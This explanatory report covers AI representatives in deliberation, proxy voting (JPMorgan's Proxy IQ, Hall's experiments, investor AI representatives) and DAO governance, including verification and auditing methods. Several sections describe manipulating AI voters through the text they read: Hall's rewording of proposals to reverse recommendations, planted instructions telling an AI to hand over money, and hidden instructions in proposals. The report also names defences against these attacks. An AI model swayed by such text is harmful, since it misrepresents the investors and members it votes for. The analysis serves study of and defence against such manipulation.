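Low and colleagues didn't survey users about trust, but a larger experiment asked people how they felt about AI representatives. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 Americans help divide a budget among four priorities on an AI topic. For deepfakes, for example, the priorities were detection tools, public education, penalties and a right to have content removed. Each person tried three methods in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four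 AI agents that played invented people. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget without a discussion.

Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system. They found the first two about equally fair. They generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt it had been "steamrolled". When asked to imagine a discussion with other humans instead, they split evenly between preferring to attend and preferring to send an agent. About 80% were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate such a system.

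Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct participation. That figure matches the questionnaire people filled in after each method, but when they rated all three side by side, agents closed a little under 60% of the gap. But people can accept a representative without much evidence that it is a good one. These participants also gave ratings while the discussion was under way, so they were paying more attention than most Habermolt users, whose agents act while they are away.

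### How much to tell a representative

A user can improve a representative by telling it more, but this takes effort and gives up privacy. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse this choice as a game between two people who have to make a joint decision. Each person's preference is a number θ, and the AI system starts with a guess μ about what people in general want. Each person chooses how much to reveal, α, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. On average, the representative then states the preference

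θ′ = λ(α)·θ + (1 − λ(α))·μ,

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. The decision T is the average of the two stated preferences, and each person wants to make their own loss as small as possible:

Loss = (θ − T)² + c(α).

The first part grows as the decision moves away from what the person wants, and c(α) is the added loss from revealing that much. In equilibrium, neither person can reduce their loss by changing only their own α.

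Suppose two flatmates send representatives to agree on a temperature, and the AI system assumes that people want 19 °C. Take λ(α) = α and c(α) = −ln(1 − α), as the researchers do in their numerical examples. If one flatmate's preference is d degrees above 19 and the other's is d′ degrees above it, the first flatmate's best choice satisfies

d · (d − (αd + α′d′)/2) = 1/(1 − α).

If both want 21 °C, then d = d′ = 2 and the equation becomes 4(1 − α) = 1/(1 − α), so each reveals half. The result is 20 °C rather than 21 because each relies partly on the other to correct the system's guess. If one wants 21 and the other 17, the equation becomes 4 = 1/(1 − α), and each reveals three-quarters to offset the other. The result is 19 °C, the same as if neither had said anything.

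The model's main result is that people who disagree have to reveal more, while people who agree have a reason to hold back. Nobody reveals everything, because the model assumes that full disclosure is infinitely costly. People close to the system's guess often reveal nothing. In the example, a flatmate within one degree of 19 °C stays silent if the other is silent too or wants a change in the same direction, but may speak up if the other pulls the decision the opposite way. Taking part directly has a fixed cost in the model, and is better for the flatmates together if that cost is below 1.69 each when they agree, or 1.39 each when they disagree.

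People have less incentive to reveal their preferences in larger groups. If twenty tenants shared a boiler and the system averaged all their stated preferences, the first tenant to speak up would gain from it only if they wanted a temperature more than about 3.2 degrees from the default. Habermolt ranks statements instead of averaging numbers, so this calculation doesn't apply directly. But its discussions had about 17 opinions each, and few users would notice a difference in the result after doing another interview.

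People can also gain influence by changing how their agent behaves. Anthis and colleagues ran nearly 6,000 discussions among agents for invented people, and measured influence by how similar the final budget was to the one each person wanted. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated exact numbers or spoke later. In a second run that used only Google's Gemini models, having an agent in the discussion brought the budget 6.2 points closer, on a 100-point scale, to what the person it represented wanted. Each step down a ten-point scale of cooperativeness added 0.34 points, so switching from the most to the least cooperative setting added about 3 points, roughly half the effect of having an agent at all. Someone who knew this could instruct their agent to behave in these ways, and someone determined to win could send several agents.

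### People who are never in the room

The most basic objection to sending an AI representative is that deliberation is supposed to change the people who take part. They hear arguments they hadn't considered, learn to defend their views and sometimes give them up. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that AI should make it easier for people to take part, without replacing their judgement. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool along these lines, in which users practise finding consensus by changing a policy and seeing how support for it shifts among AI personas based on real interviews.

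In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people still changed their minds when they sent a representative. Participants' own budgets changed by 13.9 points on average when an agent spoke for them, compared with 15.4 points when they took part themselves. But the experiment had no comparison group that just answered the same question twice, so some of the change in both cases could be inconsistency. The interview itself may also have shifted views. Low and Duys point out that a parent will lean towards a social media ban if the agent asks about children's mental health, and against it if the agent asks whether the state should control what teenagers do online.

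An AI representative has to be able to change its position to contribute much to a deliberation, which means guessing which arguments would have persuaded the person it represents. If it guesses right, the group may reach the same decision as it would have with that person present, which would meet Jarrett's criterion. But the person would still hold their old opinion and might not recognise the new one as theirs.

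Low and Duys accept that much of the value of deliberation lies in the process, but reply that most people never take part anyway. A citizens' assembly has places for a few dozen people, and a tenants' committee may approve a rent increase before most tenants hear about it. People who would not have taken part do not lose the experience of deliberating when an AI represents them.

This is a good argument for representing people who would otherwise have no say, but not for replacing those who would have come. An organiser who can choose between a weekend with fifty citizens and an afternoon with fifty thousand agents may well drop the weekend. The absent tenants could also fill in a short survey, which would record their views in their own words or choices. An agent adds the ability to respond to proposals that come up later, but the evidence is weakest for that ability. Jarrett and colleagues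 tested a single critique with simulated scores, and Habermolt's agents don't reply to arguments.

An agent could instead take the difficult questions back to its principal. It would tell the parent that a ban would require adults to prove their age, and ask whether she still supports it. She would hear at least one argument she hadn't considered and could change her mind. Replying would take her a minute or two, but Habermolt's weekly emails take about as long, and very few of its users have ever corrected an opinion.

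## Shareholder votes and JPMorgan's Proxy IQ

Shareholders can vote to remove a director or block a merger, whereas a Habermolt discussion is not binding. In 2026 JPMorgan, one of the largest American asset managers, began using an AI system called Proxy IQ to recommend how to vote its clients' shares on such questions.

### How a fund votes its shares

Someone who saves through an index fund owns part of the fund, and the fund owns the shares. The fund's manager usually votes those shares. At an annual meeting, shareholders elect directors, vote on executives' pay ("say on pay") and sometimes vote on proposals from other shareholders, such as a request for a report on carbon emissions.

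A large asset manager may hold shares in thousands of companies, and for decades managers have assumed that they should vote on everything. *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026) traces this assumption to a 1988 letter in which the US Department of Labor said that managing a pension plan's shares includes voting them. Brian Daly heads the investment management division of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, which adopted its own voting rule in 2003. The result was a market for proxy advisers, firms that research company meetings, recommend votes and handle the paperwork. Two of them, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, have about 90% of that market, according to *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* (Adams, Landau and colleagues, 2026).

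Many managers make the proxy adviser's recommendation their default vote. They can override it, but Daly remarked that overriding any default takes effort, in a speech published in full by CLS Blue Sky Blog as *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting* (2026). A saver's vote can therefore pass from the fund to its manager and on to ISS, much like a chain of delegation in the Pirate Party's software. But the saver chose only the fund and can't take back the vote without selling.

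### How far the recommendations move votes

Votes at American companies differ sharply depending on what ISS recommends. The table, from Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026), shows average support in the first half of 2026 at companies in the Russell 3000, a broad US share index.

| Type of vote | ISS in favour | ISS against | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental proposals | 33% | 14% | 19 |
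| Social proposals | 34% | 10% | 24 |
| Governance proposals | 41% | 17% | 24 |
| Say-on-pay | 94.4% | 73.5% | 21 |

Cooley, a law firm, warns that these gaps are correlations. A pay package bad enough for ISS to oppose would lose votes even if ISS had made no recommendation. Andrew Hall, who also studied the chatbots' advice in Japan, cites research suggesting that an ISS recommendation might swing votes by 20 points. An effect that large would explain nearly the whole gap, leaving little of it to investors who reached the same view on their own, so the effect in 2026 was probably smaller.

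The influence of ISS recommendations also varies with who owns the company. ISS opposed 36% of director nominees at companies that had gone public since 2016, compared with 12% overall, yet nominees at those newer companies averaged nearly 93% support. Cooley says this is probably because a few holders own much of the stock and investors give young companies more time. Even where ISS opposed a pay package, average support was well above half. Its recommendations usually change the margin more than the result, though a change in the margin can embarrass a board.

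### What Proxy IQ does

JPMorgan's asset management arm told staff in a January 2026 memo that it would stop using outside proxy advisers for US votes. Its replacement, Proxy IQ, collects and analyses data from about 3,000 annual meetings, as Fox (2026), in *JPMorgan’s Asset Management Will No Longer Use Controversial Proxy Advisors*, reported. The system also manages the voting process and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, the people who choose a fund's investments, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Romanek, in *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*

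Estimates of the money involved differ because they measure different things. *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026) reports more than $7 trillion in client assets, while ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* reports over $4.5 trillion under management. Spectrum, the investment platform that hosts Proxy IQ, held over $3 trillion in more than 11,000 portfolios at the end of 2024, according to Banking Dive. None of these figures is the value of the shares Proxy IQ covers, because the system handles only US votes and some assets, such as bonds, don't carry shareholder votes.

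Torrenzano writes that JPMorgan will rely solely on the platform, but according to the memo, portfolio managers also have a part in the decision. JPMorgan has published little about how the system works, so it is unclear how large that part is. If a recommendation becomes the vote unless a portfolio manager changes it, Proxy IQ sets the default vote, as ISS does for many of its clients. If each of the 3,000 meetings had ten items, the system would produce 30,000 recommendations, most of them within a few months. Portfolio managers are unlikely to read all of them closely, though they may well study a merger or a contested board election.

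### What the 2026 votes show

Voting results from the 2026 season show no clear sign of Proxy IQ's influence. Directors averaged 95% support and pay packages 92%, and Cooley found that results largely followed established patterns. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that average support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9%, but that fewer proposals came to a vote. Support could have risen because different proposals reached the ballot, even if no one voted differently.

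A change in how one manager votes would barely affect the totals for all shareholders. If JPMorgan's funds held 2% of a company and reversed their vote, the result would move by two percentage points. Evidence of a change would have to come from the voting records of JPMorgan's own funds. Those records are available because US mutual funds of any size must report their votes in full, according to *The Accountability Gap* (Wokaty, 2026).

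A fair comparison would need to account for the past votes of large managers. Morningstar's *US proxy voting trends 2025 in review* finds that the largest US managers supported management more, and shareholder proposals less, than the market average in each of the three years to June 2025. If JPMorgan's funds mostly backed management in 2026, that alone would not show what effect the AI system had. A better test would compare the funds' votes before and after the switch in cases where ISS opposed management. Even that would not show how often portfolio managers overruled Proxy IQ, which only JPMorgan can know.

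### Regulators turn on the proxy advisers

JPMorgan's memo came less than a month after an executive order in which President Trump accused ISS and Glass Lewis of promoting political agendas. The two firms also face Federal Trade Commission investigations and lawsuits from Florida and Texas, according to *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026). In August the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter saying it did not intend to challenge ISS's business. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026) stresses that the withdrawal is not a finding that ISS broke the law.

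The proxy advisory firms are already moving away from giving every client the same recommendation. Glass Lewis plans to drop its standard voting policy in 2027, and ISS now sells research without a recommendation.

On 2 December 2026, the SEC published its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, which confirms that a manager and an index fund can agree that the manager won't vote at all or will only abstain. They can also agree on mirror voting, in which the manager copies the split among other shareholders, or pass-through voting, in which the fund's investors decide (EconoTimes, *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes*, 2026). A study cited in the guidance found that about 3% of meetings would lack a quorum if index funds didn't take part.

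These options would make the remaining voters more powerful. Suppose index funds own 20% of a company and vote in the same proportions as everyone else. A manager with 4% of the shares would then effectively control 5% of the vote (4 out of the remaining 80). If that manager used an AI system, the system's mistakes would also carry more weight.

### Hall's home-made version

To find out how such a system might behave, Hall built two of his own, described in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*. The first was a personal delegate that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Hall worked with the model to write down his views on corporate governance, including a preference for transparency and a distrust of concentrated power. He then gave it a Microsoft shareholder proposal for a public report on how the company's AI could endanger human rights. The delegate recommended voting no, for the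 reasons Hall himself would have given. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since it covers one vote and Hall knew his own opinion when he judged the answer.

For the second system, Hall instructed an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, to follow ISS's principles, such as holding boards accountable and tying pay to performance. He gave it 35 shareholder proposals from recent years. With the right instructions, its recommendations matched ISS's on over 90% of them.

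That means at least 32 of the 35 proposals. Hall adjusted the instructions while looking at the results, so agreement on new proposals could be lower. Even with instructions fixed in advance, 32 matches would be consistent with a true agreement rate of about 77% to 98%. Hall also doesn't say how many of the proposals ISS opposed. If it opposed 25, a program that always answered no would have matched it 71% of the time. Since ISS's past recommendations attract press coverage, the model's training data may include some of them.

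Small changes to the instructions, such as emphasising "stakeholder accountability" instead of "long-term shareholder value", noticeably changed the agreement rate. A manager that replaces ISS with a language model still has to choose the model's principles, and could easily end up with a copy of ISS. Hall quotes the columnist Matt Levine, who wondered whether managers would just train their systems on the proxy advisers' track records.

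Hall then altered the text of some proposals and got both systems to reverse a recommendation. With his personal delegate, this took about ten minutes. He admits that some of his changes would look out of place in a real filing. The trial shows that such reversals are possible, but it is too small to measure how often they would happen.

### Proposals written for a few models

Hall expects people to start writing proposals for the models that will read them, much as website owners write for search engines. He imagines three AI systems controlling 80% of shareholder votes within about five years. A company or an activist would then only have to find the wording that works on each system, instead of persuading many investors. If the three systems were equally large, each would control about 27% of the votes. Governance proposals averaged 34% support in 2026, so changing one system's votes from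 no to yes could raise support for a typical proposal to 61%.

Lawyers have begun to give advice along these lines. Adams and colleagues tell companies to write less for ISS and Glass Lewis and to present their case in a way that also suits AI voting platforms. Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, suggest that companies could use AI to predict vote results. Much of this is harmless, since a clear explanation of a pay package also helps human readers and companies have long shaped their arguments to suit ISS. Hall worries about wording that would sway a model but not a person.

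Better models and better instructions both help against tampering. Recent models often recognise it and object, and Hall's ISS-style system was much harder to sway than the same model without ISS's principles. He recommends detailed instructions that make a system judge what a proposal would require the company to do and discount unsupported claims around it. A manager could also have the system judge several neutral rewordings of each proposal, and send the proposal to a person if the answers differ.

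However, a determined author can try many drafts. If each draft had an independent 2% chance of reversing a recommendation, at least one of a hundred would succeed about 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). At 0.1% per draft, that would fall to about 10%. Resistance that seems excellent in one test may therefore be inadequate against someone who can keep trying, but improving it further could make the effort hardly worthwhile.

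Those attempts also require access to the system or a very similar one. Anyone can test drafts on a public chatbot, but outsiders can't query Proxy IQ. They would have to infer its tendencies from published votes, which include the portfolio managers' own decisions. Hall's prediction is therefore much more convincing for managers who give short instructions to a widely available model and seldom check its output than for those who use an internal system with good instructions and attentive reviewers.

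Dividing votes among more systems would help only if those systems judged differently. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers, have each split their voting staff into two independent teams, but Crozier and colleagues find that the two teams often vote the same way. AI systems could also agree without anyone planning it, as the chatbots did in Japan.

### An AI representative for every investor

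Proxy IQ serves the fund manager. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), Fulay, Demir and colleagues instead propose giving each investor in a fund an AI representative. It would learn the investor's views from questions, interviews and later corrections, and explain its votes to the investor.

Managers already offer some choice through pass-through voting, but investors usually pick from a short menu of ready-made policies, such as a faith-based one. Only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot. Some investors' views also don't fit any policy on the menu. An investor might generally support climate proposals but make an exception for the industry she works in, and an AI representative could learn that exception.

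In the proposal, investor i has sᵢ in the fund and therefore a voting weight of

vᵢ = sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ.

A language model uses what it knows about the investor to estimate πᵢ, the probability that they would support a given proposal. The fund's overall support is then

support = Σ vᵢ · πᵢ.

Suppose Ana has $60,000 in a fund, and Ben and Chloe have $20,000 each. The model gives Ana a 40% chance of supporting a proposal, and Ben and Chloe 90% each. Support is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 60%. But a fund could also round each probability to a yes or a no before adding them up, and it could cast all its shares with the majority instead of dividing them. Fulay and colleagues leave both choices open, and together they can produce any of these results:

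| | Fund divides its shares | Fund votes with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the probabilities | 60% for | 100% for |
| Rounds each investor to yes or no | 40% for | 0% for |

The same three people with the same views could therefore produce anything from full support to none, depending on rules that few investors would read.

The main benefit would go to small shareholders, most of whom don't vote and so have no influence now. Fulay and colleagues argue that an AI representative could give them more say, even though handing decisions to AI usually risks giving people less. The representative could also point out the few proposals that relate to what an investor cares about. Later versions might predict how investors would vote if they had time to study each question. That would make the representative more like a trustee, with the usual difficulty that the model has to supply the informed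 opinion.

Fulay and colleagues haven't tested the idea with investors. They acknowledge that a model may predict some groups' votes better than others', that investors may lose interest in governance altogether, and that similar systems could move together, as trading programs did in the 2010 "Flash Crash". They also call AI representatives "incorruptible", which Hall's results contradict.

Low participation may be the bigger obstacle. If only 2% of investors will choose from a menu, few more are likely to sit through an interview. In the experience of Crozier and colleagues, most investors offered pass-through voting either don't take it up or choose to follow the manager's own votes. The fund would still need a way to vote for everyone without a representative. Exxon lets its small shareholders give a standing instruction to vote with management, which they can override at any meeting.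 This is easy to use and requires no AI, but shareholders can only use it to express agreement with the board.

Another option is an investor assembly, in which about 150 randomly chosen investors would discuss the difficult trade-offs and write guidelines for the manager. Unlike AI representatives, its members would hear one another's arguments, but millions of other investors would not take part directly. Fulay and colleagues suggest using both an assembly and AI representatives.

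### Instructions, training and the text itself

Someone could try to capture an AI voting system by changing its instructions, influencing the training of the model behind it, or writing the text it reads. Each method is open to different people and leaves different evidence.

The system's owner controls the instructions. An asset manager is supposed to vote on its clients' behalf, but a manager that belongs to a bank may not want to offend a company that brings the bank business. SEC staff letters, since withdrawn, let managers handle such conflicts by leaving the vote to an outside proxy adviser. Taking the work in-house removes that separation. Slanted instructions are fairly easy to detect, because an auditor can read them and run old proposals again with different wording.

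Whoever trains the model can influence votes without changing the instructions. Hall used one AI company's model to judge a proposal about another AI company's products, and a developer could have a commercial interest in such a vote. There is no sign that this affected his result, but reading the instructions wouldn't reveal it if it had. An auditor could give the same proposals to a model from a different developer and investigate any disagreements. A disagreement wouldn't show which model was at fault, and the models could also agree because they had the same bias.

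Outsiders can influence the text without access to the system. The text is public, so anyone can examine it after a suspicious vote. Shareholders write some of it, and management writes most of the rest, including the case against shareholders' proposals. In September 2026, the SEC proposed leaving the role of shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own rules in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026). If that makes proposals harder to file, activists will have fewer chances to influence AI systems through them, and management will write a larger share of what the systems read.

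### The manager's duty to clients

US law places responsibility for a fund's votes first on its manager, whereas responsibility for a citizen's AI delegate is often unclear. A manager who accepts the power to vote has a duty of care to understand the client's objectives and vote in the client's best interest. The manager also has a duty of loyalty, which includes disclosing conflicts of interest and getting the client's informed consent to them.

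The SEC says that managers should investigate enough to avoid basing votes on materially inaccurate or incomplete information. That standard applies to the problem Hall found: if a misleading proposal fooled an AI system and nobody had checked the recommendation, a regulator could ask whether the manager's investigation was reasonable. SEC chair Paul Atkins said in December 2026 that managers remain responsible for their votes when they use proxy advisers, and replacing the adviser with software probably wouldn't change that. Daly, who was enthusiastic about AI agents for this work, said that people would need to review their output and that managers would have to consider whether the process could be audited, though this was his own view and not a rule.

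The duty gives an individual saver limited help because a manager's client is normally the fund, whose board decides how much voting power the manager has. A saver can't show a breach just by disagreeing with a vote, since the duty is to serve the client's interest, not to follow each investor's opinion. The manager's role is close to the trustee model, whereas Fulay's representatives are mainly meant to be delegates.

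The two could conflict when an investor would accept a lower return to reduce carbon emissions. An ordinary fund could probably offer to vote that way if it disclosed the policy and its investors agreed. A workplace pension might not be able to, because the Labor Department has warned pension managers that relying on environmental or social factors when they vote could breach their duty. In that case, the manager would have to ignore the AI representative's prediction of the saver's vote, even if it were perfect.

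## AI delegates in online token-holder organisations

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group of people who jointly run software and a treasury on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Unlike a fund, whose manager answers to a regulator for its votes, a DAO often has neither a manager nor a regulator. Anyone can join by buying its tokens, which carry votes much as shares do. Software counts the votes and can carry out the result, for example by paying a grant, so a program can take part as easily as a person can.

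### Who votes now

A member usually has one vote per token, though most large DAOs require members to register their tokens before voting. Members can delegate their votes while keeping the tokens and any income from them. The rules resemble the Pirate Party's, except that a DAO delegate generally can't pass votes on and most members have to give all their votes to a single delegate.

Voter turnout is often well below 10%, according to Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) in *DAO-AI*. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 large DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain. In the 36 that required registration, members had registered an average of only 21% of the eligible tokens. In 39 of the 48, ten holders had more than half the voting power. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of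 872 DAOs which found that insiders, such as founders and developers, had enough votes on average to decide alone in 7.5% of them. Delegation can concentrate power further, as it did in the Pirate Party. According to Messias and Ide (2025) in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, one delegate controlled over half of all delegated votes at ENS, which gives Ethereum addresses readable names.

Not voting is often sensible, because studying a proposal takes effort and one holder's vote has little chance of changing the result (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026, *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance*). Members also give up votes for convenience. Curve, a DAO that runs a currency exchange, gives the most votes and income to members who lock up their tokens for four years. Many members let a service called Convex do the locking. They receive a substitute token that they can sell at any time, and Convex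 gets the votes. Convex now controls 53% of Curve's voting power. A company that offered convenient AI delegates could gain similar control.

AI delegates could also weaken the largest holders. Suppose members have registered a fifth of a DAO's tokens, and ten holders have 55% of those. If AI delegates registered and voted the other four-fifths, the ten holders' share would fall to 11%. But the AI delegates would have 80%, and if they all ran on one model, it would have more power than the ten holders ever had. *Toward Web 4.0* therefore proposes a limit on the combined weight of AI voters:

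Σ w(AI voters) ≤ τ · Σ w(all voters),

where w is a voter's weight and τ is the largest share a DAO will accept. No DAO enforces such a limit, and most would struggle to. In 34 of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, people register a wallet without giving their identity, and a wallet doesn't reveal whether a person or a program controls it.

### NEAR's digital twins

The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, planned to introduce AI voting in stages. Lane Rettig, a researcher at the foundation, described the plan to the news site Cointelegraph in 2025. AI systems would first advise voters, then act as delegates for groups of like-minded members. Eventually each member's digital twin would vote for them, with people still approving the most important decisions.

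There is little sign that the plan has got past the first stage. NEAR's token holders lock up tokens to gain votes in a governance body called House of Stake. A working group there explored an AI assistant that would summarise proposals and help people delegate, but the body's roadmap for April to December 2026 does not mention AI delegates.

The roadmap also pauses a scheme for officially endorsed human delegates. Of the 425 addresses that had locked tokens, only 139 had delegated to another address, and 56 of those had chosen an endorsed delegate. Some delegates had a lot of voting power but rarely voted. House of Stake concluded that people who lock their tokens tend to want direct influence. That suggests limited demand for twins among active members, but the figures exclude people who never locked tokens, who are the most likely to need a delegate.

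Twins would also make no difference to some decisions. In November 2026, House of Stake voters backed cutting the maximum rate at which NEAR issues new tokens from 2.5% to 1.6% a year. Support was 99.96%, according to EconoTimes' *NEAR House of Stake Voters Back Proposed Issuance Cut to 1.6%* (2026).

### Buterin's AI stewards

In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed giving every DAO member a personal AI "steward". *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes a language model that would learn from its owner's past messages and stated values, vote on routine matters and refer important ones to its owner. Buterin objects to ordinary delegation because people lose their influence once they delegate their votes, according to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*.

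Buterin had earlier called governing with AI a "bad idea". He predicted that if an AI system allocated funding, people would plant text everywhere telling it to give them all the money (post quoted in CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”*). Personal stewards only partly solve this problem, because text that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the others.

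Buterin also expects AI to flood DAOs with poor proposals. To filter these out, he suggests markets in which agents bet on whether a proposal will pass. Agents would earn money by predicting the vote correctly, so they would bet on a harmful proposal as readily as a useful one if both were equally likely to pass.

In *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a reply on an Ethereum research forum, BeTrueCore accepts that DAOs have low turnout and concentrated power, but wants people to keep the vote. BeTrueCore objects that an AI steward would have to interpret values that its owner could express directly by voting. The concern is reasonable because even the best model in the Brazilian experiment got almost a quarter of people's choices wrong.

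The alternative it describes, BeTrueCore, is less convincing and is still only a design. AI systems could read information but not vote. Members would make seven decisions a day in private, and nobody would see any results until 20:00. This would take one to two hours a day, which most DAO members don't have. The system would also give more weight to people whose past ethical judgements were better, so it would need a way to decide which judgements were better.

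### What DAO-AI measured

Capponi and colleagues tested an AI voter, DAO-AI, on 3,383 past proposals from eight decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). For each proposal, their software collected the text, forum comments, the votes so far, similar past proposals and market data. It then prompted GPT-4o Mini to choose the option that would most help the organisation grow in the long term. DAO-AI therefore acted as a trustee for the whole organisation and did not represent any individual member.

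The researchers recorded how often the AI voter chose the winning option. They also calculated the share of voting power that had gone to the AI's choice on each proposal:

A = Σ wᵢ · mᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is voter i's weight, and mᵢ is 1 if that voter made the same choice as the AI and 0 otherwise. Counting every voter equally gave a third measure.

The AI chose the winning option 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. On average, 91% of the voters and 91% of the voting power had made the same choice as the AI.

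| Type of proposal | Number | Human voters | AI voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two main options, calls for a change | 2,553 | 94.3% | 99.1% |
| Two main options, no change | 398 | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| Several options, calls for a change | 360 | 83.3% | 89.1% |
| Several options, no change | 71 | 42.1% | 35.7% |

The AI's lead over people depends on the averaging method. The human figures in the table average about 88% when weighted by the number of proposals, above the 76.6% in the headline comparison. Measured by voting power, the AI scored 91.2% and people scored 90.8%.

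Picking the winner was easy because it had an average of 94% of the voting power. On the 156 contested proposals, where the winner had at most 60%, the AI was right 54.2% of the time. With so few cases, its true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 62%. The data may also be incomplete, because the winners of these contested votes averaged only 37% of the voting power, which is oddly low when three-quarters of the votes had just two main options.

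The AI doesn't seem to have simply copied the running vote totals. When it had to decide at the start, without current comments or votes, its choice changed on only 4% of proposals, and it still picked the winning option 91.7% of the time. It could do this partly because most proposals called for a change and nearly all of those passed.

Capponi and colleagues also looked at how token prices moved after each vote. In three of the four groups in the table, prices rose after 46 to 52% of the AI's choices and 46 to 48% of the options the DAOs adopted. In the smallest group, the AI's figure was 32%. They take the similarity as a sign that the AI's votes made economic sense, but the price changes were bound to be similar because the AI and the DAOs mostly chose the same options.

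None of these measures shows how faithfully an AI delegate votes as its member would. By the headline figure, a delegate that predicted every winner and voted for it would still have voted against the average human voter about 23% of the time. It would be least faithful to members who usually vote for the losing side, even though they have the most reason to want their votes counted.

### Three claims about one vote

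Suppose Dana owns 400 tokens and has written a profile telling her AI delegate to be careful with the treasury. The delegate votes against spending $2 million on a security review. Dana could ask whether she authorised this vote, whether the model she chose produced it from her instructions, and whether it was what she wanted. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish whether a program reflects someone's intent, whether it received the right inputs, and whether its output came from those inputs.

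Digital signatures can show that someone with the right key authorised the vote. Dana has a secret key and a matching public one. She signs a message that lets the delegate's key vote for her, perhaps only in one DAO and only until December. The delegate signs each vote, and anyone can use the public keys to check both signatures. However, a thief who had stolen a secret key would produce an equally valid signature.

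Checking which model produced the vote is harder, because the company running the delegate could swap in a cheaper model or add its own instructions. The company can first publish digital fingerprints of the model and of Dana's profile, which are short codes that would change if anyone altered the originals. It then has to show that the vote came from the model and profile with those fingerprints, which it can do in several ways.

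The strongest is a zero-knowledge proof. The company can express the billions of additions and multiplications behind a language model's answer as a system of equations and generate a short proof that every step was correct. Anyone can check the proof without seeing Dana's profile. *Toward Web 4.0* reports that one system can generate such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Another needs 150 seconds for each piece of a word from an 8-billion-parameter model, so proving a 300-piece explanation of a vote would take 12.5 hours.

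*Toward Web 4.0* considers this far too slow for agents that have to respond in under a second. A DAO vote allows more time. House of Stake's standard process can take over 30 days from proposal to execution, so a proof that took half a day could still arrive in time. Cost and model size are bigger obstacles, as the leading models are probably far larger than the ones tested.

A fraud proof takes less computation. The company publishes the vote, and anyone can rerun the model and challenge the result within a set period. Researchers have shown that this works for a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary computers. At least one honest person has to check the vote, though. That person needs the same inputs the model had, so Dana would have to show her profile to a stranger.

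Secure hardware avoids this problem. The company runs the model in a sealed part of a chip, and the chip signs a statement of what program it loaded. This is fast enough for large models, and companies already use it. But Dana has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have extracted secrets from Intel's version by observing side effects of its calculations. Related tools can show that the proposal came from the DAO's website, but not that its contents are true.

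Even if all these methods worked perfectly, they could not show that Dana wanted to vote no. The only way to find that out is to ask her, because the model received only her profile, which is a partial record of her wishes. If the model took "careful with the treasury" to mean spending less, but Dana meant protecting it from thieves, every signature and proof would still be valid. They would also be valid if the proposal contained hidden instructions, because the model would have processed the manipulated text correctly.

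Proof of which model voted is still useful because it prevents the company from changing the model without anyone noticing. Dana can be confident that the delegate she tested last month is the one voting today. Her tests would mean very little without that assurance.

### How many votes to check

Dana can test her delegate by picking past votes at random, deciding how she would have voted, and only then looking at what it did. If it votes against her wishes at a rate p, the chance that n checks find no disagreement is

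(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For more than a few checks it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Thirty checks without a disagreement therefore give an upper bound of about 10%. Dana needs 59 clean checks to rule out an error rate of 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, and 299 to rule out 1%. If one of the first 30 checks finds a disagreement, the upper bound rises to about 15%.

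The sample has to be random, and the company must not know in advance which votes Dana will check. At 20 minutes per proposal, 59 checks would take almost 20 hours. The DAO-AI data include only 107 proposals from Uniswap, one of the best-known DAOs, so a member who checked 59 of them would have studied more than half of the decisions the delegate was supposed to handle.

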